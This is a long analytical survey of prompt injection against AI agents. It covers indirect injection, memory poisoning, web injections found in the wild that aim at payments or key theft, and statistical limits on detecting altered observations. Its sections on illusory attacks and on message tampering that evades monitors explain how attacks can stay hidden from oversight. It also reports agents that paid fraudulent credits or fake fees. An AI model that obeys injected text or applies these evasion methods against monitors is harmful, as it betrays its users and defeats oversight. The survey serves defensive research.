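# Prompt injection as manipulation of what an AI agent observes: when it can be detected and how far it can be bounded

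## What prompt injection is and how an agent's observations can be altered

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An attacker writes something that ends up in the model's input and makes the model act for the attacker instead of the person it serves. The attack can do the most harm when the model is an agent. An agent repeatedly reads something, takes an action through a tool (a function that sends an email or looks up an order, for example) and reads the result. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and anyone who can email it or edit a web page it visits can put words into its input.

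*AI agents introduced added danger, insecurity in 2026*, a December article by Higgins in the trade publication IT Brew, reports that companies' use of agents spiked during 2026. It names Meta's agent app Muse among the new security risks.

In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), a company asks an email assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant can read the inbox, look up records and issue payments. A message arrives that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should pay if that is true, but if the sender made the approval up, paying is what the sender wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the message contains no hidden instruction. The only question is whether the department head approved the refund.

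*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test environment for attacks on agents, includes a similar case. The testers planted invented manager approvals for a store credit of about $300 in a customer's case note and order record. Company guidelines, which the agent could look up, capped such credits at $100. One agent accepted the supposed approval over the cap and issued the credit. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 in two software frameworks refused and kept to the cap. The invented approval contradicted a rule that a careful agent could check, but the refund message may not contradict anything on file.

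### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background material from a document store. It may reason in writing about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the call. The result returns to the model as an observation, and the loop repeats from the fetching step.

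An observation is anything the agent reads while working that the user did not write. For example, the user might ask the refund assistant to deal with today's requests (task). The assistant opens the inbox (action) and reads the message about the approved refund (observation). It then looks up the trip (action), reads the travel record (observation), and pays or asks someone (action).

At every step, the model computes its next output from everything in its context, which is one long sequence of text. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request, the stranger's email, the travel record and whatever the model wrote in earlier steps. Conventional programs keep different kinds of input in separate channels. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent manages all of its input in a single context memory, with separators to mark where one kind ends and the next begins. However,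 the separators are part of the same sequence. The model is trained to respect them, but nothing in its design forces it to, and models still confuse their sources.

The model's own notes can hide the fact that a claim came from a stranger. Suppose the assistant reads the refund message and writes in its working notes that the approval is in order. Two steps later, the note is in the model's own words and doesn't show who first made the claim. Many agents also keep a long-term memory between sessions. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) describes attacks that plant a false fact in this memory, where it may stay unused for weeks until an unrelated conversation brings it back. So far, security researchers have demonstrated this far more often than criminals have used it.

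### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than today's agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a sentence placed inside a text for translation could make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, print a phrase of his choosing instead of translating the text. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He traced it to the practice of building products on GPT-3 by adding the customer's text to the end of a fixed instruction.

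Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so if the visitor types a command, the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. Willison hoped for the same remedy for prompt injection, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A variant of GPT-3 already had two slots, but text in the data slot could still take over the model. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that the remedy looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

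Goodside's demonstration was a direct injection, in which the attacker types into the system and targets the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker needs no access to the system, and instead places text where somebody else's model will later retrieve it. The user becomes a victim and may never see the text. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. Text on the page that was invisible to the user changed what the chat did.

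Greshake and colleagues also mapped the routes by which such text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a public page or in a code repository, where a search may retrieve it, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. A user can unknowingly paste it into a chat after copying a passage from the attacker's website. A short first text can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and it may be possible to hide text in images for models that process them. Research has since shifted toward indirect injection, which was the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025.

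### What the attacker can and cannot change

Write u for the user's task together with the developer's instructions, a₁, a₂, … for the agent's actions and o₁, o₂, … for the observations that follow them. Before step t the agent holds the history

h = (u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

and it picks its next action from a distribution π(a | h) that the model's weights determine. An attacker replaces one honest observation o with an altered one, o′. He cannot change u, the weights or the tools. In the refund case o is the inbox as it would have been, and o′ is the same inbox with one more message in it.

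*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this model. The attacker has a target action in mind, such as a payment to himself, and chooses o′ to maximise the probability that the agent takes this action at any step. He controls a single source that the agent will read. He does not know the user's task or the developer's instructions, but he may watch what the agent visibly does and try again. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which in *IterInject* is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

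The attack leaves the rule π unchanged. The agent responds to o′ exactly as it would if it had observed o′ without an attacker's interference, so it can work as designed and still pay the wrong person. A defender working within this model therefore has two options: distinguish o′ from o, or limit the damage that actions based on o′ can do.

Sources draw the boundary in different places. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts whatever the agent retrieves from long-term memory as part of the observation, which fits the laundering of claims described above. The paper also assumes that the attacker can write some of the user's input, so it covers direct injection too. Google's April 2026 description of the threat to its Workspace assistant includes malicious instructions in tools as well as in data. Tools are hard to classify. The text that a tool returns is an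 observation, and an attacker who owns the website behind the tool can write that text. The tool's description, which tells the model what the tool is for, is also text that the user did not write. A tool whose code does something other than its advertised function is a different problem, closer to ordinary malicious software.

### Commands, imitations and false claims

Altered observations differ in what they need the agent to get wrong, and defences that work on one sort can be useless against another.

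An open command tells the agent to drop its task and do something else. It exploits the fact that the model was trained to follow instructions, and it relies on the model following them wherever they appear. A customer's email that gives orders to software looks odd, so a defender can look for such orders.

An attacker can imitate a trusted source by making text look as if the developer, the user or the system wrote it, often by copying the formatting that marks such text. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's terms, this supplies a false sender. It misrepresents the text's provenance, meaning where the text came from and therefore how much authority it should carry. Software outside the model often has the correct information, for example that the text arrived through the inbox.

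A false claim that looks ordinary doesn't have to do either. The sender of the refund message may be a real employee who writes under his own name, politely asks for something the assistant is meant to provide, and lies about the approval. Honest colleagues send messages with the same wording, and whether the claim is true depends on events outside the text. We discuss later whether any detector could catch such a message from its wording alone.

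Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also class an open command as a false authorisation, because someone who writes text cancelling earlier instructions is claiming an authority they lack. This is a fair account of why the command is wrong, but the distinction is still useful to a defender because an open command is far easier to spot.

### Error rates, and a limit on every detector

A detector is a procedure that labels an observation, or the agent's reaction to it, as honest or attacked. Its false-alarm rate, α, is the share of honest inputs that it flags, and its miss rate, β, is the share of attacks that it lets through. Either rate alone can be brought to zero, α by flagging nothing and β by flagging everything. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of messages at random has α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. These add up to 1, as they do for any detector that ignores its input. A useful detector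 has to get the sum below 1, and a standard result on statistical tests gives the lowest sum any detector can reach.

Let P be the probability distribution of honest observations and Q that of the attacker's. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Now let A be the set of observations that a given detector flags. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(A), so

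α + β = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

A randomized detector does no better, because it is equivalent to an average over deterministic detectors. The argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a list of forbidden phrases and to the strongest language model available.

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.8, so a detector with 5% false alarms misses at least 75% of attacks. A hypothetical example reaches this limit. Suppose a phrase occurs in 5% of honest refund messages and 25% of fraudulent ones, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The distance between them is 0.2, and the best detector with 5% false alarms flags only the messages that contain the phrase, so it catches 25% of the frauds and misses 75%.

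The limit is only a lower bound, and the actual error can be higher. If the phrase occurs in 20% of honest messages and 40% of fraudulent ones, the distance is again 0.2. To hold false alarms at 5%, the detector can flag only one in four messages that contain the phrase, so it misses 90% of the frauds.

One message may give little away where a long series gives away a lot. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

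KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(o) log [Q(o) / P(o)],

measures how fast the evidence builds up. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of an attack by Q(o)/P(o), and KL is the average logarithm of that factor when the observations really do come from the attacker. For the phrase that occurs in 5% of honest and 25% of fraudulent messages it comes to about 0.23, with natural logarithms. Starting from even odds, a detector would need some 13 independent messages from the same source to reach odds of 20 to 1. A fraudster who wants one refund sends one message. The two measures are linked by Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so an attacker who keeps KL at or below 0.08 also keeps TV at or below 0.2.

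P and Q describe whatever the detector receives, which the defender can partly choose. If the detector receives only the email, true and invented approvals may look almost the same. If it also receives the department's log of approvals, an invented approval will have no matching entry, and the distance between honest and fraudulent pairs of email and log may come close to 1. The attacker would then have to tamper with the log as well. The attacker also controls Q and can bring it closer to P by asking for less or by writing more like other senders.

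### Injections on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count of injections on web pages so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. More than half of the initial matches were harmless, typically tutorials, documentation or articles about prompt injection. Injections are so rare that a detector with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would flag about 12 million clean pages in that crawl, far more than the 9,676 pages confirmed to contain injections.

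Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, and it is a loose one. Their search covered only public pages, so it would miss injections in emails and on pages behind a login. It would also miss disguised wording, many other languages, text inside images and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. They also report that 99% of the injections they found were attempts to override the model's task outright. That share is high largely because they searched for override phrases. A plain false claim, such as the refund example, would not have matched anything on their list.

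Site operators themselves had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections, often in technical headers that human visitors don't see. In a wider set of 15,387, which adds injections found through two services that scan internet-connected machines, 8,894 tried to make the model produce garbage or otherwise fail, and 4,093 tried to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 tried to obtain secrets, and most of the injections were not criminal in any usual sense. The researchers tested 100 of them on 13 models that were asked to summarise the page, and few worked. Small models followed 8% of them when the page came as plain text, while closed commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) across all page formats. Summarising is a mild test, though, and one success in a hundred could do more harm with an agent that can make payments or delete data.

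Google ran a similar search for its report *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), also on Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Much of what it found was pranks, self-promotion in AI search results, and attempts to keep AI readers away. The few attempts to steal data looked like amateur experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base, and three months is a short period for judging a trend.

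In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes cases from live websites, some with a plainly criminal purpose. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one text was written to make an agent with payment access send $5,000 through PayPal. Others were meant to delete files or extract secret access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the same wording on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Copying would also explain the shared wording. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of all injections in their data, and saw no evidence of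 coordination.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that by July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found a website posing as the home of a programming library. Hidden text on the site told visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency and gave them a working way to do so. In a closed test, Zscaler ran an agent with a wallet on the site, using 26 different models in turn, and four of them paid, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never the amount of the fee, so there is no evidence that the attack had worked outside the test.

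The newest figures concern tools more than web pages. Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components, including MCP servers, programs that supply agents with tools through a shared protocol. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox had flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tools, while 16% ran code on installation or loading, a more traditional method of attack. These percentages cover only the flagged servers, so they don't show how many MCP servers overall contain an injection.

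## Attacks limited by how statistically detectable they are

To stay hidden, an attacker must keep his altered observations close to honest ones, and the closer they are, the less he can steer the agent. Researchers worked out this trade-off in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, or return. The agents in that work balanced poles and moved simulated robots, and their observations were short lists of numbers, such as angles and speeds, so both attacker and defender could draw as many honest observations as they liked from a simulator. Nobody can sample honest email this way, and the results only partly carry over to language agents.

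### A budget for each observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the usual model of such attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states s, actions a, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for how the next state depends on the current state and action, and a reward at each step. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker ν who shows the agent ν(s) when the true state is s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

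The problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the agent anything, so the model gives the attacker a budget for each state s, a set B(s) of permitted substitutes that are usually near neighbours of s. Even within this budget, the attacker can ruin a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the attacker mixes up what the agent sees and cuts the optimal policy's reward to zero. A policy that picks actions at random loses nothing, because it ignores its observations. They also prove that in some of these problems no single policy is best in every state.

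They do prove a limit on the damage. The worst permitted attack lowers the agent's expected return by at most

C · max TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where the maximum runs over all states s and all substitutes ŝ in B(s). The constant C is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward for a single step, and γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. The total variation distance (TV) here compares the agent's action probabilities in two situations. It measures how sharply the agent reacts to a substitution, and has nothing to do with how visible the attack is.

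The result gives a reason to train agents to respond similarly to neighbouring states, and this training made Zhang and colleagues' agents considerably more robust. However, the guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, C is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities differ by about one percentage point or less.

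A budget is also a poor measure of stealth. Small errors in a pole's reported angle may stay within budget at every step and still add up to a motion that no real pole could make, while a large error may fit the laws of motion. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which searches automatically for attacks on agents that plan with a learned simulation of their world, still uses a budget to limit how far each pixel of the agent's view may change. It scores an attack by the reward it destroys, the erratic actions it causes, its running time and its variability, but not by whether a monitor would notice it.

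### A budget for evidence

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit the evidence that the victim can gather. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run, as the victim experiences it. Write P for the distribution of trajectories without an attack and Q for the distribution with one. An ε-illusory attack is the attack that

minimises the victim's expected return, subject to KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

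The constraint covers only what the victim sees and does, not the true states of the world. If ε = 0, P and Q are identical. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the term "perfect illusory attack" for an attack that achieves this while still changing what the victim sees. The victim learns nothing about whether it is under attack, no matter how many runs it observes.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is a natural choice here because it limits every possible test. A detector with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β must satisfy

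α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ KL(P‖Q).

If ε is 0.02 and the victim accepts a 5% false alarm rate, then by the inequality it can catch at most about 11% of attacks from a single run, however much computing power it has.

Franzmeyer and colleagues took this measure from the theory of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Cachin (1998) treated the observer's task as deciding whether a text is ordinary cover text or carries a hidden message. He measured the security of a hiding method by how far the distribution of texts with hidden messages diverges from that of ordinary cover text. When the divergence is zero, the observer can do no better than guess without reading the text. In a later version, *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000), Cachin showed that secure methods exist if the cover text meets certain conditions.

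Unlike the recipient in steganography, who is willing and knows how to extract the message, the victim of an illusory attack isn't looking for one. The ordinary-looking observation must therefore itself lead the victim to a bad action.

### An example with two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim sees a state, picks one of two actions, and receives a reward that depends on its action and the true state. Its expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 under an unconstrained attack and 1/6 under the perfect illusory attack. If the reward for a wrong action is 0, the reward for the right action must be 2 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2 to produce these returns.

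| True state and state shown | Reward | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shown as 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 shown as 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 shown as 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 shown as 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Victim sees state 1 | | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected return | | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |

The unconstrained attacker always shows the wrong state, so the victim sees state 1 in two thirds of runs instead of one third. The perfect illusory attacker always lies about state 1 but lies about state 2 only half the time, which preserves the original frequencies. Lying more often would change those frequencies and make the attack detectable. To preserve them, the victim must see state 2 in two thirds of runs. State 1 occurs in only one third, so in at least one third of runs the victim must see state 2 when it is true.

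The attacker can do five sixths of the possible damage with zero KL divergence, but any further damage makes the attack more detectable. If he shows state 1 in 43% of runs instead of 33%, the return falls from 0.17 to about 0.12 and KL rises to about 0.02. Reducing the return to zero requires a KL of (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attackers on this task and found that the measured divergence stayed within ε. For the unconstrained attack, they report that it levelled off at about 0.11, which is about half of what their stated probabilities imply.

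This analysis assumes that the victim trusts what it observes. A victim that knew the unconstrained attack was under way would do the opposite of what its observations suggested and earn its full return. The next section covers how such a victim should respond.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Designing a stealthy attack is itself a planning problem. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who can alter observations, states, actions or rewards faces a Markov decision process in which the victim is part of the environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, and it had to take the victim's whole history into account because the detectability constraint applies to complete trajectories.

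They trained him by dual ascent, a method that puts a price λ on detectability and adjusts the price as training goes on. Each round has two steps. The attacker first changes his policy to lower

(victim's expected return) + λ · (KL − ε).

Then λ changes in proportion to KL − ε, but never falls below zero. If KL is above ε, the attack is too visible, so λ rises and the attacker gives stealth more weight in the next round. If KL is below ε, λ falls and the attacker can do more harm. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) has a plus sign before λ in an earlier version, but a minus sign in the final version, which would reward visibility.

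The perfect attacks needed no training. In all four test environments, the starting positions are symmetric about a central point, so the mirror image of a start is as likely as the start itself. The attacker showed the victim this mirror image, then fed it a simulation that responded to its actions according to the true laws of motion. If the real pole leaned left, the victim saw one leaning right and moved the cart to correct it. The simulated pole responded normally while the real one fell over. This attack requires control of every observation and a working copy of the environment. The earlier version of *Illusory Attacks* points out that a perfect attack doesn't always exist.

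The victim had an anomaly detector trained only on honest runs. The detector scored how unexpected each observation was, and a decision rule raised an alarm when the scores' total grew too large. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the rule to flag 3% of honest runs. For comparison, they used the learned attack from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up by members of Zhang's team. That attack limits the size of each change but ignores detectability. The table gives the share of runs flagged, then the victim's average return. The older attack and the ε-illusory attack could change each observation by up to 0.2, on a scale where the largest observation has size 1. The perfect attack had no such limit.

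| Environment | Older learned attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 | 3.2%, −189 |
| CartPole | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 | 3.2%, 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 | 3.1%, 2,595 |
| Hopper | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 | 2.8%, 958 |

In CartPole, stealth barely weakened the attack. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the perfect attack reduced the return by less than a third. How much stealth weakens an attack therefore depends heavily on the environment, and a result from one task is a poor predictor of the result in another.

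In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the detector flagged 3.1% of honest runs and none of the attacked ones, so the attacked runs looked more regular than the honest ones. The training penalty probably explains this. Because the divergence between whole trajectories is hard to estimate, Franzmeyer and colleagues instead penalised the squared gap between the observation shown and the one the honest dynamics would predict, averaged over the last 50 steps. This pushes the attacker toward very smooth false observations, which a detector could in principle flag for being too smooth. The researchers also set ε in each environment according to how sensitive this detector was. Another detector might therefore have caught more of the trained attacks, though no test of the observations could detect the perfect ones.

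Randomised smoothing defends an agent by averaging its response over noisy copies of each observation. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that it helped less against larger changes. It improved performance under the older attacks by an average of 61% when the budget was 0.05, and by 15% when the budget was 0.2.

They also asked ten graduate students to watch short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and mark any where the system differed from the one in an introductory video. The students marked 34% of videos with no attack, 32% of videos with an illusory attack, and over 80% of videos with older attacks. Their false-alarm and miss rates add up to 1.02 for the illusory attack, which is no better than guessing, and 0.53 for the older learned attack. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot illusory attacks, and these students were not very good detectors in general, since they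 marked about a third of the videos with no attack.

### How far a hidden attack can move a language agent

The link between stealth and influence holds for any agent, including a language model, because it doesn't depend on how the agent works. Suppose the agent holds history h and reads one more observation o, drawn from P if it is honest and from Q if there is an attack. Let π(a | h, o) be the probability that it then takes action a. Replacing P by Q changes the overall probability of the action by

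|Σ [Q(o) − P(o)] π(a | h, o)| ≤ TV(P, Q),

because π always lies between 0 and 1.

The same fact follows from the limit on detectors if we treat the agent's action as an alarm. If an agent makes a payment after 2% of honest messages and 30% of attacked ones, then whether it pays serves as a detector with 2% false alarms and 70% misses. The total variation distance between honest and attacked messages must therefore be at least 0.28. Conversely, if the agent pays after 2% of honest messages and the distance is at most 0.05, the attack can raise this rate to at most 7%. It reaches 7% only if the attacker replaces messages that never lead to a payment with messages that always do.

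The same bound applies to an agent that takes many steps. P and Q are then distributions over whole sessions, and the action can be any event in a session, such as "at least one payment goes out".

A limit on KL gives a lower ceiling when the action is rare. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.005 keeps the total variation distance at or below 0.05 and the payment rate at or below 7%. Putting the payment rates directly into the inequality for α and β lowers the ceiling to about 3.7%. Rare actions are hard to make common without leaving evidence, which helps defenders because the actions they worry about most are usually rare.

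Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a counterpart of the perfect case for language agents. If two states of the world give the agent exactly the same observation, including its memory and the results of any checks it has made, the agent must take any given action with the same probability in both. This holds even when the action is right in one state and wrong in the other.

### What happens when an attack repeats

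Evidence accumulates over n independent episodes. Their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total divergence is n · KL(P‖Q). In the earlier example, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could catch at most about 11% of attacks with a KL of 0.02 from a single run. After 100 such runs, the total divergence is 2 and the limit rises to about 90%. A given detector may fall short of this limit, but the best one comes close over a long series. By Stein's lemma, a standard result, if the best detector's false-alarm rate stays fixed, its miss rate shrinks roughly like e^(−n·KL(P‖Q)).

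Suppose an attack raises the rate of payments from 2% to 7% of messages, and a monitor is given both rates and only counts payments. Each message from the attacker adds an average of about 0.039 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the sender is an attacker. Starting from even odds, which is a generous assumption, the monitor needs about 77 messages to reach 20 to 1, and by then the attacker has gained about four extra payments. If only one sender in 100,000 is an attacker, the monitor needs about 370 messages, and the attacker gains about 19 extra payments.

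*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) derives a similar limit on detecting, from a language model's outputs, that its deployed version has been altered. A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. With N samples, the advantage is at most N times the total variation distance between the original and altered versions for one sample. At a distance of 0.05, a test therefore needs at least ten samples to reach an advantage of one half. The advantage is zero for every N if the distance is exactly zero, but at any greater distance some event has a different frequency in the two versions, and a test can detect the alteration by counting that event over enough samples.

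An attacker who plans many attacks can make each one harder to detect. If he keeps the total divergence over n independent episodes at 0.08, even a detector with the full record has an advantage of at most 0.2. Split equally, this total allows a divergence of 0.08/n per episode, which by Pinsker's inequality raises the probability of a payment by at most 0.2/√n. Over n episodes, he gains at most 0.2√n extra payments on average, or two in 100 episodes and 20 in 10,000. His total gain can keep growing, but only with the square root of the number of attempts. The calculation assumes that the monitor keeps records and can link the attempts to each other. An attacker can prevent this linking by using a new address for every company.

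### Where the argument weakens for text

The bound limits how often an agent takes an action, but not how often that action is a mistake. In the two-state example, the perfect illusory attack leaves every frequency unchanged, including how often the victim chooses each action, yet reduces the victim's return by five sixths.

As a text example, suppose an attacker has broken into a customer's mailbox and changes the account number in a genuine refund request before it is sent. The agent pays such requests as often as before, but the money goes to the attacker. P and Q are far apart here, because a detector given the attacker's account number would catch every altered request. But the defender doesn't know that number in advance, and honest requests also contain unfamiliar numbers, so the defender can't tell the altered request from the rest. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection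 for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found a similar limitation in a detector that records only which operations an agent performs. The detector recorded the same value whether the agent recalled a harmless decoy or the attacker's address from memory before sending something. To catch such attacks, the defender would have to record the destination of each message or payment and compare it with one already on file.

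Statistical detection is also difficult because nobody knows the distribution of honest text. A defender can simulate as many honest pole-balancing runs as needed, but honest email varies between companies and from month to month, and most messages have never occurred before. A detector can easily flag this variation as an attack. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a statistical detector of prompt injection that compared a model's behaviour with a baseline. On held-out data, it scored an attacked case higher than an honest one 82% of the time. When the inputs were as varied as in real use, it flagged 92% of honest cases. Comparing each response only with earlier responses to the same test question cut false alarms to 30% and still caught all the strong attacks. The detector still missed about 40% of attacks in which the model carried out the injected instruction without leaving a trace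 in its output.

Attackers don't know the distribution either, so they can't prove that an email stays below a given ε. But they may not need to, because they can start from a real message and change one fact, or have a language model write something typical.

The attacks on language agents most similar to illusory attacks limit detectability with substitutes for KL divergence. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou et al., 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts messages between cooperating language agents and tries to damage their shared task as much as possible without a monitoring language model flagging any of the changes. The monitor checks whether each message fits the sender and the task, and whether it contains anything malicious. To avoid detection, the attacker keeps every altered message close to the original in meaning and wording, spreads the damage over several rounds,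 and sometimes leaves a message unchanged.

This has the same form as Franzmeyer and colleagues' problem, but the constraint is much weaker. It covers only one monitor, and requiring similarity to the original message is closer to Zhang and colleagues' budget than to a limit on evidence. A refund request with a different account number would be very similar to the original, while an honest colleague might have written a completely different message without arousing suspicion.

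*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) comes closer to a statistical limit. It studies attacks that change facts in an agent's long-term memory. To pass the paper's plausibility checks, an altered entry must contain only names, dates and accounts that occur in permitted records, arrive through a permitted source, and have wording that does not score as unusual under a language model. These checks do not establish whether the altered fact is true. The paper also estimates how well a fixed family of detectors can separate altered entries from matching clean ones, and puts an upper bound on that separation.

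That bound can be measured because every detector in the family gives a score between 0 and 1, and the average of such scores can be estimated accurately from a moderate number of examples. The total variation distance covers all possible detectors, and no realistic sample of free text is large enough to estimate it. A low figure for the family therefore means that these detectors would perform poorly, though a better one might exist. The figure can still help a defender choose among products, but it can't serve as the 0.05 in the payment example.

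The victim may also have only one chance to detect the attack. Accumulating evidence helps against an attacker who wants many small payments, but an attacker may want only one large transfer and can tolerate being discovered after the money is gone.

An attack can be hard to detect on average even when each malicious message is blatant. Suppose an attacker leaves 95 of every 100 messages alone and replaces the other five with overt commands that no honest sender would write. The total variation distance between honest mail, P, and this mixture, Q, is 0.05, and KL(P‖Q) is about 0.051. From one randomly chosen message, a detector could hardly tell whether the mailbox is under attack. Yet the agent may obey all five commands, and a filter that reads every message may catch all five. The divergence in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), is infinite because honest mail never contains such commands,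 so a single one is enough to reveal the attack. Anyone who quotes a stealth limit for a language agent therefore has to specify whether it applies to the stream of messages or to each attacked message.

Injection attackers are also more limited than the illusory attacker, who controlled everything the victim saw and could keep the imaginary pole consistent with itself to the end. Someone who writes to an assistant's inbox usually controls only one of several sources. The earlier version of *Illusory Attacks* considers victims with a channel that the attacker cannot alter, which it calls "reality feedback". For the refund assistant, the department's log of approvals is such a channel.

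## Games between an attacker who supplies information and an agent that acts on it

In the last section, the victim trusted whatever it observed. But designers of real agents know that strangers can send their agents messages. They could build a refund assistant that treats every claimed approval as possibly fake, and a fraudster could expect this and adapt. Economists study such situations as games between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who acts on what the sender communicates. Here the sender is whoever wrote the message, and the receiver is the agent.

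For the examples below, suppose 30% of refund claims are genuine and the agent should pay only if it is at least 90% sure a claim is genuine. The 30% is the agent's prior, its belief before it reads the message. If paying a genuine claim gains G and paying a false one loses L, paying is worthwhile when the agent's belief is at least L/(L + G), so the 90% threshold applies when L is nine times G.

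### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a game in which neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. The sender learns the state of the world, for example whether the department head approved the refund, and sends a message. The receiver updates its belief based on the message and acts. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it, whether it is true or false, does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. In equilibrium each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the receiver's beliefs match how the sender behaves.

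Suppose the sender wants the payment whether or not the claim is true. Every message he uses must then be equally likely to lead to payment, because he would drop any that worked less well. The agent's beliefs after his messages must average to its prior of 30%, so at least one message leaves its belief at or below 30%. The agent doesn't pay after that message, so it doesn't pay after any. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (MIT, 2024) gives this as a standard case in which no equilibrium is informative, along with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

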